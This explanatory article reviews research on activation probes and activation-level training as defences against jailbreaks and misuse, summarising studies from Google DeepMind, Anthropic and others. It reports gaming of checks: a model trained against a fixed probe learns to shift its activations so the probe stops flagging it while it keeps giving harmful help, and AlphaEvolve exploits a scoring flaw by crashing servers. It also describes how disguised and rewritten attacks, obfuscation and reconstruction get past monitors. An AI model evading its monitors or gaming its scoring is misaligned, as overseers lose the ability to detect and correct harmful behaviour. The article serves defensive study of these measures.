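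The exponential average missed almost no attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and three quarters of harmless conversations about security. That many false positives would make it unusable for blocking prompts automatically. A version of MultiMax with 20 vectors missed none of the long-context attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts, so even a perfect detection rate is not very informative without the false positive rate.

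The selected probe kept most of the gain with much less computation, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, it would wrongly flag about 7,000 of a million ordinary coding prompts. Flash would wrongly flag about 3,000, though it was more likely than the probe to flag harmless prompts about security.

The results depend heavily on the weights used to set the threshold. In an earlier version of the study, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks, and they report both sets of results. Under the old weights, the selected probe flagged only 0.21% of ordinary prompts but missed 70% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 42% under the new weights.

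The paper also combines all nine test results into one overall error for each detector. Flash has the lowest, at 2.04%, and the selected probe has 2.64%, although the text states that one of the probes outperformed every language model. These figures are hard to interpret. Applying the published weights to the nine published rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, so the researchers seem to have combined the results in some other way.

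A probe with a low overall error can also have a serious weakness. The researchers searched through about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best-scoring versions of a program. The search didn't use jailbreaks to score the designs. One early design had an overall error of 2.87%, close to the selected probe's, but it missed 42% of existing jailbreaks, while the selected probe missed 2.41%.

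### Existing jailbreaks and rewritten attacks

For the jailbreak test, the researchers made 17,108 prompts by applying publicly known jailbreak methods to their short attack prompts. The mean probe missed 70% of them, and the exponential-average probe missed 3%. The mean probe probably failed for the same reason as on the long prompts, since many jailbreaks add text around a request.

The selected probe and the attention probe each missed 2.4% of these jailbreaks, compared with 8.6% and 10.0% of plain attacks, respectively. Adding a known jailbreak seems to have made a request easier to detect. The probes hadn't trained on jailbreaks, so they couldn't have learned to recognise particular ones. But the added text may raise the score, as Yin and colleagues found for some attention heads in Llama models. Harmless requests with the same additions would have tested this, but none of the nine test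 sets contained any.

The selected probe still missed 2.41% of the 17,108 prompts, or about 400, all made with public methods. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their probes are far from adversarially robust, though they suspect that some of the misses are due to wrong labels.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, rewrote each attack prompt once so that the request formed a natural part of a story. The selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten prompts, almost five times its miss rate on plain short attacks. Flash's miss rate rose from 8.58% to 20.65%.

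The three probes performed very differently on long prompts but about equally badly on rewritten attacks. Of 431 such attacks, the selected probe missed 183, the attention probe 187 and the mean probe 205. A better aggregation rule solved most of the long-context problem but made little difference to these three probes' results on the rewritten attacks. This may be because the rewriting changed the activations throughout the text, leaving no short run of high-scoring tokens for a window to capture.

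The exponential average missed only 14% of the rewritten attacks, so some signal might remain, which complicates this explanation. But it also flags 75% of harmless conversations about security, so it may be catching disguised attacks largely because it flags most longer texts on the subject. Testing it on harmless stories about hacking would help settle this, since it would have to tell them apart from the rewritten attacks.

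### Checking that the rewritten requests still worked

A rewritten prompt can go unflagged because it is no longer harmful. Suppose a model rewrites a request for attack code as a story in which a character only talks about hacking, and Gemini replies with harmless fiction. The probe should not flag that prompt, so counting it as a miss would understate the probe's accuracy and overstate the attack's success.

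Kramár and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the monitor missed the prompt and the model's response was at least as harmful as a reference answer. A language model compared the two answers. The reference came from a version of Gemini without safety training, which was given the original request before any rewriting. Because the reference is an answer to the original request, an attacker can't succeed by asking for something milder.

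Most experiments on edited activations don't establish whether the model would still have given the help when the probe score fell. This check does address that question, because the input is real text and the researchers examined the output. The result still depends on a language model's judgement of harm, which may miss harmful outputs or flag harmless ones. The paper doesn't describe a similar check for the existing jailbreaks, so some of the 400 or so that got past the selected probe may not have produced anything useful.

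The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instruction they gave the rewriting model. In early runs, the scoring counted a missing response as a successful attack, so AlphaEvolve found prompts long enough to crash the servers. The researchers then changed the scoring to count missing responses as failures.

With the corrected scoring, the improved instruction raised the success rate of a single rewrite from 20% to 26%. The 26% is an attack success rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the selected probe's 42% false negative rate.

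### Why a single rewrite understates what an attacker can do

This test was closer to static than adaptive, although the paper calls the dataset "adaptive red teaming". AlphaEvolve had adjusted the general instruction in response to a monitor's outputs, but once Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the prompts, every detector received the same set. Nobody revised a prompt after a particular probe flagged it.

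The researchers had first built a more adaptive attacker. It made up to ten attempts at each request and learned after each one whether the monitor had flagged the prompt and whether the model had given harmful help. They ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests and compared it with a simpler attacker that made the same number of attempts but always started afresh. If M of the N first attempts at a request succeed, the chance that at least one of T fresh attempts succeeds is

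1 − (1 − M/N)^T

Starting over worked better whenever the attacker had more than one attempt. Giving the attacker examples of successes and failures from other runs reversed the result, but by a negligible margin. The researchers therefore kept the single rewrite, which was much simpler and used fewer resources.

This comparison shows that the attacking model made poor use of feedback, but a skilled person or a better search method might learn much more from each refusal or flag.

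The formula also shows why the success rate for single attempts understates the threat from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 26% chance of success on every request, ten attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. If 26% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the rate after ten attempts would still be 26%. The actual rate is presumably between these two, but it can't be determined from the published rates.

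Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, to support the view that preventing such attacks is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

### Why Google deployed the probes anyway

The findings nevertheless informed Google DeepMind's decision to deploy probes against cyber misuse. One reason is that current training methods don't reliably make a model refuse harmful requests, so developers need another defence. Having a comparably capable language model check every prompt could double the cost of running the service. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers, and the selected probe had comparable error rates on most of the test sets.

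Another reason is that a probe can be combined with a language model. The researchers also tested a cascade with two thresholds for the probe's score. The cascade passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its overall error was lowest when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. It could also have a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. Most of the differences were within the margin of error, and the researchers plotted these results by trying many thresholds on the test data, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it would be in use.

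Against an adaptive attacker, the cascade's benefit depends on the score the probe gives the disguised prompt. If the score falls between the thresholds, the prompt has to fool Flash as well, and Flash missed only half as many rewritten attacks as the selected probe did. If the score falls below the lower threshold, Flash never receives the prompt. The paper doesn't break down the cascade's errors by type of attack, so it is unclear how often each case occurs.

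The researchers also see probes as a supplement to measures that deal with users rather than single prompts. An attacker who needs many attempts on Google's own service will probably trigger the probe several times, and the company can act on that pattern even if the last attempt gets through. This wouldn't stop someone who already had a working prompt.

The tests covered only prompts, and Kramár and colleagues name probes on the model's replies as an important next step. The jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B that removed the harm signal from the prompt but not from the reply give some reason to think such probes would help. The rewritten attacks would be a good test of them, because the researchers have already checked that these attacks lead to harmful answers.

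## Training experiments: whether robustness learned on activations holds against prompts

Google DeepMind's tests left Gemini unchanged, so a prompt that got past the probe still reached a model that might answer it. A developer can also retrain the model to resist such prompts on its own. Several methods do this by working directly on activations, so the developer doesn't have to guess what future jailbreaks will look like. But the model may learn to withstand changes to its activations that no user can make, while remaining vulnerable to prompts. Retraining also changes the activations that a probe takes as input, so even a safer model may need a new probe.

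### Training against the worst nearby activation

In ordinary adversarial training, a developer searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains it to respond correctly to them. Latent adversarial training searches over activations instead. Split the model at some layer, so that f computes the activations at that layer from an input x, and g computes the output from those activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, adjust the weights θ of both parts to reach

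min over θ of the sum over i of [ max over ||δᵢ|| ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is the correct output for input xᵢ and the loss L is larger the further the model's output is from it. For each input, the inner maximum picks the edit δ, no longer than ε, that does the most damage. The outer minimum then changes the weights so that even this edit does little. In practice, a gradient-based search looks for each edit and may miss the worst one, so the training doesn't prove anything about the edits it didn't find.

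Casper and colleagues hypothesized that a failure that is hard to trigger with any input may be easier to trigger from inside the model, because the later layers work with fewer and more abstract features than the input contains. Training against edited activations could then repair failures that no known prompt triggers. This was their goal, rather than stopping attackers who can edit activations. They note that some edited activations can't be produced by any input, and they count this as an advantage because it lets the training go beyond the failures that developers already know how to provoke.

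This training protects against a prompt only if the prompt moves the activations no further than the edits did. Suppose a harmful request has the activation (2, 1), and the trained model refuses it under every edit of length up to 1. If a jailbreak version has the activation (2.6, 1.8), it is 1 away, so the model refuses it too. A version at (0, 1) is 2 away, so the training doesn't cover it. Raising the limit ε to 2 would cover it, but would also cover a harmless request at (1, 0), which is only 1.41 away. The same activation can't lead to both a refusal and an answer, so the developer has to accept some wrong refusals or leave the second jailbreak uncovered.

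Jailbreaks also add tokens. Later layers use the activations of every token, so edits to the tokens of the original request don't cover what the model picks up from the added ones.

### Early results for latent adversarial training

Casper and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model. They first implanted trojans, which are hidden faults that a particular trigger sets off, and then trained each model further on clean data. They compared training methods by the best trade-offs each achieved between performance on ordinary data and performance under attacks not used in training.

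On images, latent adversarial training produced all of the best trade-offs. Against 18 unfamiliar types of attack, it improved the area under the trade-off curve 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most versions of the model became more vulnerable to these attacks after ordinary adversarial training.

The text classifier is closer to an activation probe. It decided whether a passage describes someone being injured, and the researchers tested it on passages that people had written to fool such classifiers. Neither training method used adversarial text. One perturbed the embeddings, and the other, latent training, perturbed layer 3 of 24. Here latent training's improvement was only 1.1% larger than that of embedding training, and latent training wasn't better at every point on the curve. The researchers had also chosen which layer to perturb partly by its performance under attack,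 which may have slightly favoured latent training. On language models, they found settings in which both kinds of training made a model more likely to respond to its trojan.

A year later, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, looked at what the training changes inside a model. They compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with one version trained against edited embeddings and another trained against edits at the fourth layer. In each, they computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless instructions, as Yin and colleagues later did, and scaled it to a vector r of length 1. They then removed it from every activation x,

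x′ = x − (r·x) r

and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. With its own direction removed, the embedding-trained model refused 38% of them, the original 20% and the latent-trained model 17%. The confidence intervals of the last two overlap, so latent training didn't clearly make the model worse than the original, but it certainly didn't help.

Latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over many. In the latent-trained model, two components accounted for about 74% of the variance in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with 54% in the original model. A single direction therefore captures more of the refusal, and the one from the latent-trained model was the most damaging to all three models. The latent-trained model did hold up better against the original model's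 direction than against its own.

This attack changed activations and was tested on a single model, so it doesn't predict how the model would handle jailbreaks. It does show that robustness to bounded edits at the fourth layer doesn't guarantee robustness to removing a direction at every layer.

### Circuit breakers: rerouting harmful activations or reading them

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, took a different approach. They reasoned that jailbreaks vary endlessly but all have to end in a harmful reply, so they trained the model to lose the activations it uses to write one. Let h be the original model's activation for some token and h′ the retrained model's. On harmful replies, the loss is

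max(0, cosine similarity of h and h′)

and on harmless text it is ||h − h′||, which keeps ordinary behaviour in place. If h is (2, 1), moving h′ to (−1, 2) brings the first loss to zero, because the two vectors are orthogonal. The later layers then no longer get the activations they relied on, and the harmful reply breaks down.

This rerouting lowered the attack success rate, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test without an attack, from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. Scores on general ability fell by less than 1%. The training included none of the attacks.

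Two of the nine attacks edited embeddings or activations directly. On the rerouted Mistral model, they succeeded 15.7% and 6.2% of the time, while PAIR, which only rewrites the text of the request, succeeded 23.3% of the time. In principle, embedding edits can't be weaker than text, because an experimenter can always insert the embeddings of real words. The search for edits did not find the attacks that PAIR found, so a developer can't treat the success rate of an activation-space attack as an upper bound on the success rate of prompt attacks.

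Zou and colleagues also tested a defence that takes less compute and only reads the model's activations, without changing the model. A probe scores every token of the reply, and the system replaces the reply with a refusal if any score exceeds a threshold. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network with two hidden layers (an MLP) on the same texts they had used for rerouting. They set the thresholds so that each probe interrupted roughly as many ordinary conversations as the rerouted model refused, about 3.5% on Mistral-7B and 6.2% on Llama-3-8B.

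The table gives attack success rates in per cent. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix to the request, and TAP-T is an automated jailbreak pipeline.

| Model and defence | Plain request | Hand-written jailbreaks | TAP-T | GCG | Edited embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no defence | 57.8 | 77.4 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 92.1 |
| Mistral, linear probe | 16.6 | 7.4 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
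| Mistral, MLP probe | 12.5 | 5.2 | 26.2 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| Mistral, rerouting | 4.9 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3, no defence | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.4 | 44.5 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3, linear probe | 6.6 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3, MLP probe | 5.8 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3, rerouting | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 9.6 |

Rerouting had the lowest average on both models, but the MLP probe beat it in two of the five tests on Mistral. On Llama-3, the averages were 9.0% for the linear probe, 6.8% for the MLP probe and 3.1% for rerouting.

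The probe doesn't change the model, so dividing an attack's success rate with the probe by its success rate without it gives roughly the share of harmful replies that the probe missed. The MLP probe missed 14% on Mistral and 15% on Llama-3 for edited embeddings, and 31% and 36% for TAP-T. So the activation-space attack, which overcame the models' refusals almost every time, fooled the probe less often than TAP-T's text prompts did. The embedding edits were optimized only to produce a harmful answer, and the probe could usually detect from the activations that the model was writing one.

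The researchers caution that the attackers didn't know about the probe and didn't optimise against it. They say adversarial attacks can generally defeat probes easily, and attribute this probe's results to its monitoring the whole reply. Bailey and colleagues' later attacks on probes the attacker knew about support this caution. The comparison with rerouting is also uneven, because an attack that searches for weaknesses in the rerouted model already targets that defence.

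A developer who wants both defences can't keep using the old probe. The linear probe from the earlier two-coordinate example, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, scores (2, 1) at 2 but the rerouted activation (−1, 2) at −5, so it would no longer flag the reply. Zou and colleagues suggest training a new probe to detect when the circuit breaker has tripped. This looks feasible because the activations change direction sharply from layer 10 onwards and often grow much longer.

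### Simulating the activations of unknown jailbreaks

A defence trained on known jailbreaks, like a probe trained on them, can be less effective against other kinds. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Steering Beyond the Support* with an existing method that corrects Mistral-7B's activations as the model runs. They measure harm with StrongREJECT, which uses a language model to rate how harmful and useful a reply is, here from 0 to 100. After the method was trained on GCG alone, GCG jailbreaks scored 8.8, while five other kinds averaged 32.3, compared with 59.0 without any defence.

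Chen and colleagues' alternative, published in May 2026, uses no jailbreaks in training. It starts from the activations of plain harmful requests that the model refuses and adds directions that strongly change the model's later activations. Of 128 directions, an average of 62 per request turned the refusal into an answer on Llama-3-8B, and 94 did on Mistral-7B. Chen and colleagues treat the altered activations as simulated jailbroken activations.

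The defence itself is a small neural network, u, that assigns a height to every point in latent space. While the model runs, the system repeatedly moves each activation uphill,

h ← h + η∇u(h)

where η is the step size and ∇u(h) is the slope at h. Training puts refusal activations at the top, keeps the ground flat around harmless activations and makes it steep around simulated jailbroken ones. It alternates between finding simulated activations where the slope is too weak to correct them and steepening the slope there. This is the same min-max idea as latent adversarial training, except that the language model's own weights stay fixed.

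The researchers compared the method with circuit breakers and a later version of latent adversarial training on six kinds of real jailbreak. Each cell shows the average StrongREJECT score, followed by the share of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts that the model refused.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 / 7% | 59.7 / 2% | 33.3 / 5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.1 / 38% | 6.7 / 32% | 5.8 / 28% |
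| Circuit breakers | 3.9 / 49% | 5.4 / 83% | 5.7 / 36% |
| Simulated activations | 4.0 / 17% | 5.3 / 21% | 4.5 / 23% |

All three defences were trained on activations, and all three reduced harm from real prompts. They also made the models refuse many more harmless prompts, as expected from the example with ε. In 2024, circuit breakers had seemed to cause almost no extra refusals when tested on ordinary conversations. The new method's lower refusal rates may partly reflect its training data, some of which also came from OR-Bench.

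To explain the gains, Chen and colleagues measured how well the simulated activations covered real ones. For each kind of jailbreak, they found the ten directions along which its real activations vary most. The coverage of a simulated activation h is the share of its squared length that lies along those directions,

||Ph||² / ||h||²

where P is the projection onto them. They then averaged the 20 highest values. If real jailbreaks varied only along the first coordinate, a simulated activation at (3, 4) would have a coverage of 9/25 = 0.36, and one at (4, 3) would have 0.64.

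An ablation on Llama-3-8B removed the search for activations that the defence handled badly. Without the search, coverage of real jailbreaks stayed low throughout training, and the StrongREJECT score fell slowly and levelled off at a worse value. With it, coverage of every kind of jailbreak rose quickly and the score fell quickly. A third version searched only for activations that made the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase. It covered a few kinds of jailbreak and then stopped improving.

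This pattern fits the idea that training must reach the regions where real jailbreaks lie. But removing the search also made the training examples easier, which alone could have weakened the defence. Coverage is also a crude measure, since a point at (−4, 3) gets the same value as one on the opposite side at (4, 3), and 20 good points are enough for a high value. Chen and colleagues call coverage a proxy and don't claim that it proves the cause.

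In the one adaptive test, GCG searched for suffixes on the defended Mistral model. The score rose from 7.1 in the static test to 12.6, and to 15.5 when the search also used the defence's own gradient. Without the defence, it was 63.3. The defence therefore kept most of its effect, although it let through about twice as much harm as in the static test.

### Making a jailbreak look like a plain request

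The other study from May 2026 put adaptive attackers at its centre. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained five models that reason before they answer. They took about 100 harmful requests for each model and paired each with a jailbreak version. The training pulls the jailbreak's activations towards those that the original model computes for the plain request, by minimising

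the sum over layers ℓ and shared tokens t of ||h′(jailbreak)[ℓ, t] − h(plain)[ℓ, t]||²

The two prompts usually share only about six tokens, which the chat template places between the user's message and the reply, and the training acts only at those tokens. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on the same pairs to reproduce the text of the original model's reply to the plain request.

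The adaptive test used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker made up to 40 attempts at each request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the attacker obtained harmful help.

| Model | Static: no defence | Activation training | Output training | Adaptive: no defence | Activation training | Output training |
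|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 | 5 | 0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63 | 0 | 18 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63 | 2 | 51 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74 | 11 | 14 | 88 | 33 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30 | 1 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 15 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that robustness learned on activations can hold against prompts, because the attackers could adapt to the defence and still almost never succeeded on three models. An attacker that learns by trial and error needs some partial successes, though, and a model that refuses nearly everything gives it few. The attackers also started from examples in the style of PAIR, which had supplied the training pairs too. The researchers didn't test gradient-based attacks, which they say might succeed.

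Shah and colleagues applied the same training to prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document or other data that the model processes. After activation training, static injections succeeded less than 3% of the time on Qwen3-8B, but an adaptive attacker with eight attempts per case succeeded 59% of the time. Across the five models, the adaptive attacker's success rate ranged from 37% to almost 100%. This attacker was only trying to make the reply start with a particular word.

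The jailbreak defence also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points, while output training lowered them by 0.4 to 2.4 points.

Robustness to prompts didn't make the models robust to edits of their activations. The researchers averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared tokens, which gave a single direction for each layer. On Qwen3-8B, subtracting this direction from the trained model's activations made it comply with most jailbreaks again, and adding it to the original model's activations made that model refuse almost all of them. Qwen3-1.7B behaved similarly, and the other three models showed weaker or one-sided effects. An attacker who runs the model can therefore undo the defence, even if a user who can only send text may find no way round it.

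### When the training carried over

Suppose a boundary in latent space separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. A plain harmful request has an activation on the refusing side, at a distance m from the boundary, and a jailbreak moves that activation a distance r towards the boundary. The model refuses as long as r is smaller than m. Latent adversarial training is meant to increase m, while activation consistency training is meant to reduce r. If m is 2 and r is 3, the jailbreak works. It still works if training raises m to 2.5, but it fails if training instead halves r to 1.5.

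In practice, widening the margin works only if the edits used in training move activations as far as real jailbreaks do, and in the same directions. Chen and colleagues' ablation is consistent with this. A wider margin also takes in more harmless prompts, which led all three defences in their comparison to refuse some of them wrongly.

Reducing r avoids some of this, because it trains only on activations that actual jailbreaks produce, not on unreachable ones. The model must already refuse the plain request, since matching a jailbreak to a request that the model answers would achieve nothing. And r must stay small for jailbreaks that weren't in the training pairs, which only an adaptive test can check.

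The token positions that training acts on probably matter as well. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the chat template mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, and activation consistency training acts on those same tokens. When Shah and colleagues replaced a trained model's reasoning with compliant reasoning from the original model, it still refused at least 98% of jailbreaks, so the decision seems to come early. A model can't deal with a prompt injection that early, because it has to keep using the data containing the injection to do the user's task, and each new token of the reply can draw on the hidden instruction again. That may be why the same training worked so much less well against prompt injections.

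### Using a probe's score as the training signal

If a probe can recognise harmful replies, a developer might train the model to lower the probe's score. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against such tools "the most forbidden technique", because the model may learn to evade the monitor and keep the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tests when this happens. The researchers started with two models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral-7B, whose developers hadn't trained it to refuse, and a copy of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed.

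The model writes replies, a probe scores each token at layer 19, and training lowers those scores. A second loss term penalises changes to the model's answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers either kept the probe fixed or updated it after every change to the model, using the current model's activations on the same labelled texts.

They compared a single linear probe with a polytope, a region bounded by several flat surfaces. Their polytope uses 16 probes and counts a token as harmful if any of them gives a positive score, so the safe region is where all 16 agree. With scores z₁ to z₁₆, the training loss for one token is

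the sum over k of max(0, 1 + zₖ)

and reaches zero only when every score is −1 or lower. With just two probes and scores of −2 and 0.5, the loss would be 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. The probes take the activation after it has passed through one extra nonlinear layer, so the region can have curved edges in the original latent space.

The next table gives StrongREJECT scores, rescaled to 0–100, on 40 harmful requests. In the prefill attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply.

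| Training | Mistral: plain | GCG | Prefill | Llama-3: plain | GCG | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 52 | 77 | 76 | 34 | 72 |
| Fixed linear probe | 61 | 37 | 60 | 53 | 32 | 41 |
| Updated linear probe | 6 | 1 | 3 | 22 | 13 | 14 |
| Fixed polytope | 67 | 38 | 60 | 63 | 37 | 64 |
| Updated polytope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Training against a fixed probe mostly moved the models' activations. The training loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful help. The activations for harmful and harmless replies shifted together, in the direction opposite the probe's weight vector, until both were on the side the probe doesn't flag. In the two-coordinate example, suppose harmful replies are at (2, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 1), with scores of 2 and −2. Adding (−1.6, 0.8) to both lowers the scores to −2 and −6. The probe now flags neither, but the two are as easy to tell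 apart as before, and changing the probe's bias from −1 to 3 would restore the original scores.

Updating the probe closes this escape, and harmful output then fell. The updated polytope did far better than the fixed linear probe, but the two differ in both shape and whether they were updated. Updating the linear probe was enough to lower Mistral's score on plain requests from 61 to 6. When the researchers trained a completely new probe after every step, the linear version did better than the polytope on Llama-3 (10 versus 22). Based on their full comparison of four detectors, they attribute the gain mainly to refitting the probe and less to its shape.

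The selected models produced less harmful output, but at most 1% of their replies were explicit refusals. Other replies changed the subject, appeared to comply without giving usable instructions, or broke down into repetition, especially on Mistral. One model answered a request about bombs with a chicken recipe. The probe penalises harmful activations but doesn't specify what a good reply looks like.

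A parallel experiment on honesty avoided this problem. Training against updated probes raised Qwen3-14B's honesty from 47% to between 63% and 75% of cases in which a prompt pressed it to contradict its own beliefs, and its replies stayed coherent. The researchers chose the best version using the same 100 prompts they used to measure honesty, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

The models also withstood an edit to their weights that removes refusal directions. Their scores on plain requests changed by −3 to +7 points, whereas the same edit raised the standard Llama-3-8B's score from 9 to 76. The retrained models hardly use refusals, so the edit had little to remove.

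The evidence that the training protects against jailbreaks is weaker than it appears from the table. Neither attack adapted to the training, so the researchers say the results can't establish that the models are secure. GCG was also a poor test because it produced less harm than asking directly on both starting models.

### Whether a probe still works afterwards

The fixed probe failed as a monitor of the model trained against it, but a fresh one worked. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained fresh linear probes on the final models and tested them on held-out texts. After training with updated probes, the fresh probes' AUROC for harmfulness was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the starting models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99. Even on models trained against a fixed linear probe, fresh probes scored 0.88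 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama-3. On three other sets of texts about harm, the fresh probes scored between 0.91 and 1.00.

So a developer who trains against a probe needs to replace it, which requires labelled texts but no new kind of detector. However, the main test used existing questions and answers, so it measured whether the model's activations still distinguish harmful text written by someone else, whereas a monitor in use has to classify the model's own replies. In one harmless recipe from a retrained model, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", much as the probe in McKenzie and colleagues' tests reacted to "emergency".

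The researchers attacked the retrained models but not the new probes, so the AUROC figures don't show how often an attacker could get past a new probe.

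## Human red-teaming and production traffic

A developer can test a probe against adaptive attackers by red-teaming, which means paying people to attack the system the probe protects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published offline tests of probes in 2025. In January 2026, it published results from a red-teaming programme and from a month of ordinary traffic.

### Offline tests and a warning

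Anthropic was already using external classifiers to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls them constitutional classifiers because a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content guides the generation of their training data. They are effective but expensive. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for cheaper detectors that reuse the main model's computations in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

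They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons, and compared them with external classifiers of several sizes. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of questions and 2,500 prompts that red-teamers had used to get harmful answers. A probe that took an exponential average of its token scores did slightly better than a classifier 2% of the main model's size. A probe that took the mean did worse than the smallest classifier they tested, because long prompts diluted the harmful part. Long prompts later caused the same problem in Google DeepMind's tests.

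A cascade, in which a probe screened every prompt and passed only suspicious ones to the largest classifier, cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. At some thresholds, it did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two detectors made different mistakes, so the probe screened out more of the classifier's false alarms than its correct flags.

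But the red-teamers had written their prompts to beat other classifiers on other models, so this was a static test. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do worse than external classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is part of the model being attacked. Cascades are also vulnerable because a prompt never reaches the detector that uses more compute if an attacker can get the one that uses less to classify it as harmless. The researchers therefore call for adaptive red-teaming before anyone deploys these methods.

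### What a disguise costs the attacker

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports human red-teaming and covers four successive versions of Anthropic's defence. The oldest used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, each of which processed only its own text. Two families of attack got past it. Reconstruction attacks scatter the harmful request through harmless text, and output obfuscation disguises the answer, sometimes so thoroughly that only someone who has seen the prompt can understand it.

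These disguises also make the model's task harder. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with and without two of the attacks. The model got 74.2% right without an attack, 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the attacks removed about 85% and 51%, respectively, of the model's advantage over guessing.

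So a text that evades a classifier may not get the attacker much useful help. A developer can't count on this, though, because the two attacks reduced the model's ability by such different amounts. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that preserve more of that ability. The questions were also harmless and difficult, and a disguise might harm the model's answers less on an easier harmful request.

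The researchers did not design either attack to fool a probe. A probe may work better on disguised text than an external classifier does, because the protected model has to extract the request's meaning before it can answer, and the probe takes its input from the same computation. But the meaning might not appear in a form that a linear probe can detect. CodeAttack, for example, removed most of the harm signal from Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the prompt, and the model still complied.

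Anthropic's next version replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but increased compute by half. The following version used a cascade of two exchange classifiers and needed much less compute. The last version added a probe as the first stage.

### A probe on all layers at once

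Most of the probes described so far read a single layer. This one joins a token's activations from every layer into one long vector and applies the usual formula, w·x + b. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation, that takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. An external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe runs while the model writes and can stop the answer partway, so it needs a usable score at every token. But the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. An exchange labelled harmful may have a harmless opening, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score.

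Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first is logit smoothing, which averages the scores of the last 16 tokens:

mⱼ = (sⱼ₋₁₅ + … + sⱼ) / 16

Here sⱼ is token j's score before the sigmoid. A single stray token then has little effect. When the probe is in use, an exponential average replaces this window because it requires storing only one number.

The other change is a softmax-weighted loss, which decides how much each position counts towards the penalty. Position j gets the weight

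uⱼ = e^(mⱼ) / (sum over all positions k of e^(mₖ))

and the total penalty is the sum of each position's cross-entropy multiplied by its weight. Positions with high scores count for most of the total.

Suppose an exchange has three positions with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 4. If the exchange is harmful and only its last part contains the harm, a developer would want these scores. An ordinary average of the cross-entropy would give a penalty of 2.04, nearly all of it for the harmless opening, while the weighted loss gives 0.02. If the exchange is harmless, the 4 is a false alarm, and the weighted loss raises the penalty from 1.37 to 4.01, which suits a detector that can end an answer with a single flag.

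This probe uses softmax only in training, to set how much each mistake counts. The attention probes in the Gemini tests use it to combine token scores into one score for a text.

Both changes lowered the attack success rate, which was highest for a probe trained with neither and lowest for a probe trained with both. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results, as did using fewer layers.

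### About 7,000 old attacks

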